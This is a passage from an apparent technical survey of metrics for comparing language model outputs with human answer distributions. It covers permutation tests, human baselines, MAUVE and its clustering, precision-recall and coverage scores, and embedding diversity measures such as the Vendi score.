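An evaluator can also correct the bias. Frongillo and colleagues showed that an exact correction exists for squared distance. For total variation distance, Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance estimated for a perfect model. This works well for good models but overcorrects for bad ones, whose estimates have little bias to remove. On the yes/no question with 100 answers per side, it would turn a correct estimate of 0.30 into 0.24.

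A *permutation test* checks whether chance alone could explain the distance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses one to compare a model's replies to two versions of a prompt, and the same steps work for comparing a model with people. The evaluator pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance. The evaluator repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. The plug-in bias doesn't invalidate the test, because it affects the shuffled groups as well.

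With 100 answers from each distribution, a test at the usual 5% level would detect a difference between 50/50 and 60/40 less than a third of the time, so a model that passes may still be wrong by ten percentage points. With enough data, though, a model will fail however small its error. If the test compares texts by a similarity measure, passing means only that it found no difference that the measure can detect.

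Confidence intervals give a better idea of the size of an error, but the usual way of computing them, bootstrapping, is unreliable when the divergence is near zero. Bootstrapping redraws answers at random from the original samples, which adds a second round of noise and tends to make the interval too high. An interval for the difference between two models on the same questions is less affected if the models have equal sample sizes and similar accuracy.

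The most informative benchmark for a model's distance from a human sample is often the distance between that sample and a second sample of people. This *human-to-human baseline* shows the distance to expect when opinion doesn't really differ. It has to use samples of the same size as the model comparison and be recalculated for each subgroup of a survey, since smaller groups have noisier shares.

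An imperfect model can beat this baseline. On the A/B/C question, two groups of 100 people differ by a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average. If the evaluator can read the model's probabilities directly, a perfect model is only about 0.05 from a group of 100, because only the group's answers have sampling noise. A slightly wrong model can therefore still be less than 0.07 away.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' rankings of the questions. For the average answer, the correlation between the halves was 0.98, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for the models. But on a measure of ideological differences, the halves had a correlation of only 0.35, while a model fine-tuned on data from 2024 had a correlation of 0.47 with half the respondents. The model had no sampling noise of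 its own, so its higher correlation doesn't show that it understood ideology better than people do.

### Turning short answers into counts

Evaluators can count free-text replies by sorting them into groups and treating each group as one answer. This works best for short replies. In *Every Answer Matters*, Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) collected 100 human answers to each of 101 questions about everyday situations. For example, people read "putting cheese on the pizza" and named a tool someone might use, such as hands or a spoon.

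Cheng and colleagues' automatic method converts each human answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar words, and sorts the embeddings into clusters. It matches each model answer to these clusters, adds one imaginary answer to every cluster to avoid zeros, and computes the KL divergence from the human shares to the model's. They chose 100 answers per question because a theoretical bound shows that, with eight clusters, this many answers leaves a less than 5% chance that the observed human shares have a KL divergence of 0.2 or more from the true shares.

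The automatic method was checked against one in which people did the clustering and matching. Across many artificial sets of answers, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the human-assisted ones, compared with about 0.25 or less for an older method based on ranked lists. The correlation was 0.71 for sets with missing answers and 0.64 for sets with answers in the wrong order of popularity, but only 0.19 for sets with the right order and the wrong shares. The automatic scores can therefore show whether a model gives the common answers, but they are a poor guide to whether it gives them in the right proportions.

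On the test questions, GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.66, and the best result for any model was 0.61. A second group of people, with 30 answers per question, had a divergence of 0.06. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The human divergence was 0.18 on the development questions, which suggests that a baseline from about 50 questions is uncertain.

Jo used both survey options and free answers to study whether training a model on the share of people who give each answer carries over to new questions. For the survey options, Jo trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with the log score on 70% of OpinionQA's 1,506 questions. Its average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones. The best single temperature gave 0.17, and tuning the temperature for each question gave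 0.11. In a separate experiment with more of Pew's surveys, training on one topic, such as politics or COVID-19, improved the match on almost every other topic.

The free answers came from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey question. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. These answers have no natural distance between them, so Jo used total variation distance.

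Jo first calculated total variation distance using only the answers people had given, halving the sum of the gaps between the human shares and the model's probabilities. The distance was about 0.5 before training and fell only to 0.45 afterwards. The first figure is too low, because the untrained model gave those answers almost no probability. Halving the sum assumes that probability missing from one answer reappears at another, but here it was on text that Jo had left out. With one extra outcome for "anything else", the distance before training would have been close to 1. Jo acknowledges that total variation distance isn't appropriate when the probabilities don't add up to 1.

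In the second method, the model generated 100 answers, which Jo clustered by their embeddings and matched to the human answers. Jo then added up the model's probabilities within each cluster and rescaled the sums to total 1. After training, the average distance was 0.67 on unseen questions and 0.60 on the training questions, which Jo reports as improvements of 7 and 14 percentage points over the untrained model. On about 30% of questions, the untrained model had a distance of 1 because none of its answers matched a human one. Training reduced that share to 20% on unseen questions and 10% on the training questions.

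A distance of 0.67 is far too large to be sampling noise from 100 respondents, so the model did match people poorly. The size of the mismatch depends on how the answers were clustered. Jo grouped answers at a cosine distance of up to 0.65, which is a loose criterion. If it merged magazines with newspapers, a model that generated only "magazines" would get full credit for both. Rescaling also hides the probability of any answer the model didn't generate.

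The survey result is stronger evidence that training on human shares can work, but it comes from a single small model, so it doesn't establish how much larger models would gain. Training also had side effects. The model trained on survey options became less accurate on a general-knowledge test. The one trained on *Family Feud* became more accurate, but it stopped partway through about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

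### MAUVE

MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is a popular measure for comparing collections of longer human and model-written texts. GPT-2 Large turns a few thousand texts from each collection into embeddings, and the k-means algorithm sorts all the embeddings together into k clusters, 500 by default. The distribution q is the share of human texts that fall in each cluster, and p is the share of model texts.

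The remaining steps compare p and q with mixtures of the two, r = λq + (1 − λ)p, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. KL(p‖r) is large if the model writes texts that people rarely write, and KL(q‖r) is large if people write texts that the model rarely writes. Both are finite because the mixture includes every cluster that either side uses. Each λ gives one point on a curve:

(exp(−5 KL(p‖r)), exp(−5 KL(q‖r)))

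MAUVE is the area under this curve. If the distributions are equal, both coordinates are 1 for every λ and the area is 1, the best possible score. With A, B and C as the clusters, the always-A model has the point (0.44, 0.70) at λ = ½. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two KL divergences at λ = ½, so it uses only one point of the curve that MAUVE measures in full.

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on continuations of web pages. Text from the largest GPT-2 model scored 0.02 when the model always chose the most likely next token, which makes it repeat itself. Ordinary sampling scored 0.88, and nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens, scored 0.94. Human judges also preferred nucleus sampling, although its log loss on human text can be infinite. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with judgements of how human-like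 the text was. This correlation is impressive, but the test was narrow because all eight combinations used versions of GPT-2.

### The clusters matter more than the divergence

Pillutla and colleagues credited MAUVE's success to its curve. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, tested this by computing several divergences both with clusters and with simple statistical models of the texts. Every divergence agreed better with human judgements when computed with clusters. With clusters, Jensen-Shannon divergence and KL(p‖q) did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve, so the curve isn't needed.

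Pimentel and colleagues suggest that MAUVE's clusters help because they ignore surface details that good models rarely get wrong. The clusters don't work by approximating the true KL divergence between texts, since differences within a cluster also contribute to that divergence and MAUVE ignores them. Pimentel and colleagues also found that the probabilities estimated from clusters were negatively correlated with the probabilities GPT-2 actually gave to its texts.

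One experiment tested what the clusters ignore by comparing 2,500 human-written web texts with another 2,500 that had been altered. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the scores, and the altered texts still scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2's text. Cutting the texts to a third of their length changed the scores more, and shuffling the words changed them a great deal. Clusters made from general web text also reflected whether a review was positive or negative, but didn't reliably identify topics or authors. Separating topics or authors required clusters made from texts in which that was a main difference.

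The choice of embedding and the length of the texts also affect the score. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) confirms that MAUVE can miss random words inserted at the start of a text when the embedding comes from the last token. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) found that several popular embedding models process only the first 75 to 256 tokens, and that weaker models gave the same generated texts a higher score. In *GEMCo* (2026), which tested a substitute for private counselling conversations, the shorter and longer halves of the real messages scored only 0.06 against each other. A model could therefore score badly there just for writing messages of the wrong length.

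### Choosing the number of clusters

Studies disagree about whether small samples raise or lower MAUVE. *GEMCo* reports that the score rises with the number of texts, while *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) found that smaller samples inflate it. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposite errors that can explain the disagreement. Small samples make distributions look further apart than they are, and coarse clusters make them look closer. *GEMCo* always used 25 clusters, so more texts meant less noise and a higher score. If the number of clusters grows with the sample, as in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, a small sample also has coarser clusters, which can raise the score by more than the noise lowers it.

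A common rule is to use one cluster for every ten texts. The number of clusters then grows in proportion to the number of texts, so collecting more texts never reduces the noise. If the clusters were equally large, two samples of human text would have a total variation distance of about 0.18 at any sample size. Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE still hadn't stabilized after 5,000 texts under this rule.

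Liu and colleagues derive a different rule. For k clusters and n texts, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error from noise grows like √(k/n), and the error from coarse clusters can shrink like 1/k. The two are equal when k is n^(1/3), which is about 17 for 5,000 texts, though the theory leaves out constant factors. It also assumes ideal clusters, which k-means may not find.

MAUVE's rankings are more stable than its values. Pillutla and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models with anywhere from 100 to 5,000 clusters. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, recommends using equal sample sizes, doing several runs with different random samples, and reporting the standard error. It also warns that two samples from the same source may not score 1, so a MAUVE of 0.9 is hard to interpret without a score comparing two sets of human text at the same settings.

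Kornhardt and colleagues propose SOL, a measure that doesn't use clusters. It represents each text by a language model's internal states at every token, projects these states onto many random lines and compares the projections using Wasserstein distances, which require only sorting on a line. SOL detected the changes at the start of texts that MAUVE missed, gave more stable estimates and agreed better with human rankings.

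None of these tests shows that a measure can detect a change in opinions. To check this, an evaluator can take human texts whose authors' views are known and build two collections that differ only in the share of each view. If the measured divergence between a 70/20/10 split and a 90/8/2 split is no larger than between two random samples with the same split, the measure can't show whether a model has kept the minority views.

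## What do coverage scores measure?

Coverage scores measure how much a model leaves out of what people write. A divergence combines these omissions and the opposite error, writing things that people don't write, in one number. An evaluator worried about lost minority views mainly wants to know about the omissions, so a separate score for them is more useful.

Researchers use "coverage" for several quantities. Here *coverage* means the share of the target's answers or viewpoints that a model's outputs include. *Yield* is the number of distinct valid outputs in a fixed number of attempts, and measuring it requires a test of validity but no human sample. The *validity rate* is the share of outputs that are acceptable, or that fall within the range of a human reference. Sorensen and colleagues also use "coverage" for the total probability that a model gives to valid answers, which is a validity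 rate. Statisticians use it for how often an interval contains the true value, which does not measure the variety of a model's answers. Some researchers also measure how many viewpoints a single response presents, whereas the scores below compare many outputs.

### Counting distinct valid outputs

Sorensen and colleagues measured yield on 22 tasks whose outputs a program can check for validity. They drew 100 outputs per task from each model, removed invalid outputs and exact duplicates, and counted the rest. The yield is therefore 100 times the validity rate times the share of valid outputs that are distinct.

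When the prompt contained only a description of the task, over 70% of the instruction-tuned models' outputs were valid, but most were repeats. Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts, and Llama produced 24. The pretrained models repeated themselves much less, but fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid. Adding three examples to the prompt reversed the ranking:

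| Average yield from 100 attempts | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |

A yield therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the number of attempts, and what counts as a duplicate. Exact matching works for short answers, but it would count two copies of a story that differ by one comma as distinct outputs. For open-ended requests, Sorensen and colleagues used a trained classifier to find duplicates and asked four people to judge each output's validity.

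Yield doesn't depend on how often people give each answer. If every answer x in a list is valid, the expected yield from n independent outputs is Σ (1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ), which is highest when the model gives all answers equally often. On the A/B/C question, ten outputs from a model that matches the human shares of 70/20/10 include 2.54 distinct answers on average, compared with 2.95 for a model that gives each answer a third of the time.

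### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

For most creative writing, no program can list or check the valid outputs, so the evaluator needs a sample of human writing. The usual methods come from image generation. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines *precision* as the probability that a model's output falls within the support of the target, and *recall* as the probability that a real example falls within the support of the model. Precision is a validity rate, and recall is a form of coverage. On the A/B/C question, the always-A model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7.

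Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate a support from samples by turning each image into an embedding and drawing a sphere around it that reaches its kth nearest neighbour in the same collection. The estimated support is the region covered by all the spheres. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside the real images' spheres, and recall is the share of real images that lie inside the generated images' spheres. When they restricted an image generator to its most typical face, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the restriction, precision fell and recall rose.

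Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the method to text, using embeddings from GPT-2 Large, 4,000 texts per collection and the fourth nearest neighbour. In one of their examples, the reference collection contained news articles about world affairs and sport. A collection with only world affairs and a collection with two extra topics had almost the same MAUVE score, but precision and recall distinguished them, because the first had low recall and the second had low precision. Among the Llama 2 and Mistral models they tested, those tuned for chat generally had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained ones.

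The literal definition of recall is of little use for language models. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its support contains every text and its recall is 1 unless a sampling method removes some tokens. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, note that changing the temperature doesn't change the support. An estimated recall below 1 therefore reflects which texts are likely to appear in a sample of a given size.

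Verine and colleagues instead use a curve that takes the probabilities into account. For each value of λ, recall is

Σ min(q(x), p(x)/λ)

An answer counts in full if the model gives it at least λ times as often as people do. Suppose a model's shares on the A/B/C question are 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. When λ is close to zero, its recall is 1, because it can produce all three answers. At λ = 0.1 its recall is 0.90, and at λ = 1 it is 0.72, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. According to *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025), the nearest-neighbour scores correspond to the ends of such curves. For recall, this is the end where λ is zero and it doesn't matter how often the model gives an answer.

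### Density and coverage

Outliers can inflate nearest-neighbour recall because the spheres surround the model's outputs. A piece of gibberish far from all the other outputs gets a very large sphere, which may contain many human texts unlike anything the model wrote. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding distorted images to a generator's output raised its recall by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another.

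The alternative draws spheres only around the real examples. *Coverage* is the share of real examples whose sphere contains at least one generated example. *Density*, which replaces precision, is the average number of spheres that a generated example falls in, divided by k. It can exceed 1 when the generated examples cluster in the densest part of the real data. Adding the distorted images raised coverage by less than 2%.

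Coverage also has a known expected value for a perfect model. If the two samples are large and equal in size, each of a real example's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The example's sphere contains no generated example only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5, a perfect model's expected coverage is about 0.97. Recall has no such formula, and in a test with two samples from the same distribution it was 0.67.

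In another test, the real data formed ten equal clusters and the simulated model gradually moved its samples into one of them. Recall hardly changed until that cluster held about 90% of the samples, while coverage fell steadily. A model that gives one view nine times out of ten could therefore have good recall as long as it sometimes gives the others.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested coverage and five similar scores on artificial data for which the right result was known. Coverage passed only 5 of 14 tests, although these included both tests in which a model lost clusters. All six scores missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. This is worrying for anyone measuring opinions, because texts with opposite views can have similar embeddings. All six scores also varied with the number of examples, and many still did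 at around 10,000. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can show whether a model is good, as opposed to better than another model. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a version of coverage that falls in proportion to the share of bad samples, which would make a single value easier to interpret.

### How much human writing do models reach?

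Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, use a human-to-human baseline, so they don't need an absolute scale. They randomly split the human answers into a reference sample and a held-out sample of equal size, and draw the same number of outputs from the model. They then measure how much of the reference sample the model's outputs cover and how much the held-out answers cover.

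All the texts are turned into embeddings by the same program, and a statistical method fitted only to the reference sample reduces the number of dimensions. For each reference answer, the researchers find the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. The median of these distances is the radius ε, which they use for every answer. Two scores follow:

coverage = share of reference answers with a model output within ε

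in-boundary rate = share of model outputs with a reference answer within ε

The in-boundary rate is a validity rate that counts an answer as valid if it is close to a human answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate both scores with possible uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a lash. The model's first suggestion is close to two of the human answers and its second is close to one, so its coverage is 3/4. Its third is not close to any of them, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3, even though a rope can be used as a lash.

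The three tasks in the full study were to give uses for a rope, name ten words as different from each other as possible, and write a Harry Potter story of 200 to 250 words. The samples contained 2,000 answers each for the rope and story tasks and 500 for the word task. The table gives averages over five models and 50 random splits of the human answers.

| | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Harry Potter stories |
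|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, temperature 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Coverage, temperature 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Coverage, held-out people | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| In-boundary rate, temperature 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| In-boundary rate, temperature 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks and slightly lowered the in-boundary rate. But every model reached less of the reference sample than the held-out people did. The models' average in-boundary rates were higher than people's. About a tenth of human answers fall outside the boundary because they are unusual, so a rate above the human baseline suggests that a model keeps to typical answers and doesn't show that its answers are better. For example, at temperature 0.3, one Qwen model had an in-boundary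 rate of 0.996 on the rope task but a coverage of only 0.095.

The models fell furthest behind people on unusual answers. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference answers from central to peripheral, then compared the highest-coverage model on each task with the held-out people, both overall and on the outermost 30% of answers. On the word task, the model reached 75% as many reference answers as the people did overall, but only 24% as many in the outer group. The figures were 70% and 41% for rope uses, and 62% and 41% for stories.

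The measured gap depends heavily on the radius. On the rope task, the models' average coverage was 40% of the human baseline at the median radius, 21% with the radius at the 25th percentile of the distances, and 76% at the 90th. The models stayed below the baseline at every radius and with two other embedding programs. The study is good evidence that these models covered less than people did, but a claim like "models cover half of human writing" is meaningless without the radius.

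The meaning of "reach" also varies by task. Two people and two language models judged whether pairs of nearby texts were clearly similar. For rope uses, they found 77% of the pairs that counted as covered clearly similar, compared with 23% of the rest. For stories, only 32% of the covered pairs clearly shared a specific event, compared with 11% of the rest. So a covered rope use is usually one the model also suggested, while a covered story may share little more than a theme or setting with the model's.

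Some of the gap on the story task may be because the human texts were stories that fans had published on a website, while the models answered a one-line request. The human baseline could also be slightly too high, because the rope and story data don't identify the authors, so the same person's writing could appear in both samples. The five models were all open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, released by early 2025. They are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about those.

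### Why coverage is not proper

Suppose a model gives n independent answers to a question, and the evaluator then checks whether a randomly chosen person's answer is among them. The model misses answer x with probability (1 − p(x))ⁿ, so the expected coverage, weighted by the human shares, is

Σ q(x) (1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ)

With n = 1, this is the improper linear score. With more answers, repeating the most popular one brings less benefit, so the model does better by spreading its probability. Moving a tiny amount of probability to answer x raises expected coverage at a rate of

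n q(x) (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹

The best distribution makes this rate equal for all the answers the model gives, because otherwise the model could raise its score by moving probability from one answer to another. If matching the human shares were best, q(x)(1 − q(x))ⁿ⁻¹ would be the same for A, B and C. With two samples, it is 0.21 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.09 for C, so the model can raise its score by moving probability from C to A. The three values are not equal for any other number of samples.

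| Number of samples | Best model shares (A, B, C) | Best coverage | Coverage with the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.700 | 0.540 |
| 2 | (0.78, 0.22, 0) | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| 20 | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) | 0.9998 | 0.986 |

With two samples, the model with the best coverage score never gives the answer that 10% of people choose, but with 20 samples it gives that answer three times as often as people do. As the number of samples grows, the best-scoring model comes closer to giving each of the three answers equally often, so tuning a model for coverage pushes it toward shares that depend on the evaluator's sample size. A human-to-human baseline doesn't fix this, because with 20 samples a model that gives the three answers equally often covers more of the human answers than a second group of people does.

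The one exception is a yes/no question scored with two samples, where coverage is highest when the model matches the human shares. Coverage gives the same reward as the two-sample Brier estimate when a model answer matches the person's, but omits the penalty for two model answers that match only each other. With only two possible answers, two misses must match each other, so the penalty adds no new information and the two scores rank models identically. With three samples, the model with the highest coverage no longer matches the human shares. If 90% of people say yes, it says yes 75% of the time.

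The argument applies to Yang and colleagues' coverage, which uses the same radius everywhere, but not to Naeem and colleagues' version, whose spheres are smaller where human texts are more common. Let r be the ratio of the model's density to the human density around a human text. With large samples of equal size, the chance that the text's sphere contains no model output is about 1/(1 + r)ᵏ. This function is convex, so its average over the human texts is lowest when r is 1 everywhere, that is, when the two distributions match.

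Suppose A, B and C are three well-separated clusters of texts, and the model writes like people within each cluster. With k = 5, the expected coverage is 0.97 for a model that produces the clusters in the same proportions as people, 0.90 for one that produces each a third of the time, and 0.69 for one that always produces A. This version of coverage does depend on frequency, but only in large samples and only for differences that affect the embedding. With a larger k, coverage soon reaches its maximum of 1. When Yang and colleagues tried such local spheres with k = 15, the human baseline was almost exactly 1 on two of the three tasks.

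Except in that version, coverage measures whether a model ever gives an answer, not how often. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found the same difference in book reviews written by language models. It counted a topic as covered if at least one review mentioned it, and models could cover the topics in human reviews without mentioning them in similar proportions. High coverage is relevant evidence that a model can express a minority view. To test whether it expresses that view as often as people do, an evaluator needs a proper score or a comparison of shares.

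### Why more variety brings more invalid text

The fall in the in-boundary rate at higher temperatures is an example of a wider trade-off between validity and diversity. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) traced this trade-off to the probabilities that 14 language models give to individual tokens. The paper defines validity as the total probability of valid responses. Diversity is e raised to the entropy of the model's valid responses, then divided by the number of possible valid responses. It equals 1 when the model gives every valid response equally often, so a model that matches the human shares on the A/B/C question scores only 0.74.

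Coverage scores detect two problems, one of which is that a model can rank invalid tokens above valid ones. Nucleus sampling and other methods that cut off the least probable tokens work well only if the valid tokens rank first. In one test, a Qwen model had begun a story with "In". Two of the possible next tokens led to good stories: the one ranked 201st, which led to a story about "Obsidian City", and the one ranked 507th, which turned the opening into "Inebriated". But the token ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded", so any cutoff low enough to allow "Inebriated" also allows "Ineeded".

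These losses compound over a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the valid texts remain possible (0.9²⁰). If 1% of the tokens it keeps are invalid and the model picks at random among the kept tokens, 18% of the texts contain an invalid token. A stricter cutoff reduces the share of texts with an invalid token but also rules out more valid texts. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better. However, the validity labels came from another language model and matched human judgments only 81% of the time. Labeling mistakes would make valid and invalid tokens look more mixed in the ranking than they are.

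The other problem is the shape of the distribution. Even when the valid tokens rank first, the model gives the top few far too much probability and leaves a long tail of invalid tokens. Raising the temperature moves probability from the top tokens to less common valid ones, but also to the invalid tail, where thousands of tiny probabilities add up. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, a model with almost perfect validity loses at least about half its diversity at every step with more than one valid choice, so at most about 0.1% remains after ten such steps.

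Tasks with a known list of valid answers can separate ranking errors from cutoff errors without a judge. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, and a filter kept as many top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid ones. The model reached perfect validity and diversity with this filter, so it had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary filters failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. When models had to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, even this filter fell short, so the ranking was wrong too.

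Verine and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about temperature from the precision-recall curve. In the simplified case they analyse, recall typically rises with temperature at first but then falls below its starting point as more of the output becomes invalid. They recommend training a model for high recall and then lowering the temperature to improve precision. Sorensen and colleagues' results also suggest that training can achieve more than changing the sampling settings. After training on Spectrum Suite, Gemma's yield from a description alone was 40.5 distinct valid outputs in 100, compared with 6.2 for the better of its ordinary versions. The trained models still had the highest yields when the researchers used the best of eight temperatures for each model.

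## What does embedding diversity measure?

To measure *embedding diversity*, an evaluator draws several outputs from a model, turns each into an embedding and calculates how far apart the embeddings are. Coverage scores need either a sample of human writing or a way to check which outputs are valid, but embedding diversity needs neither. The score can reveal that a model repeats itself, but it doesn't compare the outputs with human answers.

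### Average distance and the effective number of outputs

The simplest version is the *mean pairwise cosine distance*. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The evaluator subtracts this similarity from 1 and averages the result over every pair of outputs for the same prompt.

The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, expresses diversity as the effective number of different outputs. For K outputs, the evaluator puts all the similarities in a matrix with K rows and K columns, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by K. The matrix has K *eigenvalues*, which add up to 1 and describe how the outputs divide among independent directions. If these are λ₁ to λ_K, the score is

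Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

or e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues.

For four identical texts, every similarity is 1. The eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their entropy is 0, and the score is 1. For four completely dissimilar texts, the eigenvalues are all ¼, their entropy is ln 4, and the score is 4.

| Four texts | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.00 | 1.00 |
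| Three identical, one wholly different | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Two identical pairs, wholly different from each other | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| All wholly different | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The two measures rank the second and third rows in opposite order. Four loose paraphrases get a slightly higher Vendi score than three copies of one text plus a real alternative, but a much lower mean distance.

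The Vendi score also depends on the number of outputs. Suppose a model matches the human shares of 70/20/10 on the A/B/C question, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Its Vendi score is 2.23 in a very large sample but averages 1.79 with four outputs. Its mean pairwise distance averages 0.46 at any sample size.

### Words, embeddings and judges

Older diversity measures count shared words. *Vocabulary diversity* is the fraction of the distinct words in two texts that appear in only one of them. "I support the tax" and "I oppose the tax" use five distinct words and share three, so their vocabulary diversity is 0.4. "I support the tax" and "This levy has my backing" share no words, so their vocabulary diversity is 1, although they express the same view.

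Embedding measures should handle paraphrases better than measures based on word sequences, and the two can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its stages of training. On creative writing, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while the mean cosine distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories' wording became more varied, but the stories became more alike in what the embedding represents.

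What an embedding represents depends on how its developers trained it. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the mean distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With an embedding of style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. The similar distances in meaning are weak evidence that the models had as many ideas as people. The distances were measured across the whole collection, so much of the variety probably came from the topics, which were the same for both. A model that wrote the same essay every time it received a given topic could still score well.

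A third option is to use a classifier or another language model to judge whether two outputs differ in substance. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) defines a different test for each of eight kinds of task. Two solutions to a mathematics problem differ if they use different strategies, two stories if they differ in elements such as tone or genre, and two pieces of advice if they express different viewpoints. The judge compares every pair of outputs, and the evaluator links the equivalent ones and counts the resulting groups. This can undercount the distinct outputs, because if the judge matches the first output with the second and the second with the third, all three form one group even if the judge found the first and third different.

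### A kernel score without the human answers

With cosine similarity as its kernel, the kernel score is

1 − (mean pairwise distance among model outputs) − 2 × (mean similarity to human answers)

Embedding diversity compares a model's outputs with each other but not with people's responses. The full score includes both comparisons, and the comparison with people limits how much a model can gain by spreading out. If a model already matches the target, making its outputs more varied loses at least as much through lower similarity to people as it gains through variety. Without that comparison, more variety always improves the score.

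In terms of distances, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

2 × (model–human distance) − (model–model distance) − (human–human distance)

The table shows this for the A/B/C question, where the distance is 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones. The human–human distance is 0.46.

| Model's shares (A, B, C) | Model–model distance | Vendi score, large sample | Model–human distance | Squared discrepancy |
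|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.46 | 2.23 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Reversed (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.46 | 2.23 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Even thirds | 0.67 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Always A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The model with the reversed shares is exactly as diverse as people, but it gives the least popular answer 70% of the time. A model that produced three kinds of gibberish in a 70/20/10 ratio would have the same diversity. The model that gives each answer a third of the time is the most diverse of the four, but by this measure of distance it is farther from the target than the model that always answers A.

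An evaluator with a sample of human answers could compare the sample's diversity with that of the model's answers. Equal distributions have equal diversity, so a gap too large to be sampling noise is evidence of a mismatch. Finding no gap is only weak evidence of a match, because reversing the shares of two answers can change the distribution without changing its diversity.

### Agreement, collapse and noise

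A low diversity score can mean that a model has lost good answers or that the question has only one good answer. Jain and colleagues include questions with a single correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. When they raised the temperature or asked for different responses, models gave an average of about two different answers in five attempts. At most one of these could be right, but the change would improve a diversity score.

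High diversity is just as ambiguous. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations about values and controversial topics. The reasoning model's first training stage, which used examples from two other models, cut the mean cosine distance by 78%. But according to a classifier that detects contradictions, the model's outputs still tended to contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different positions or was incoherent.

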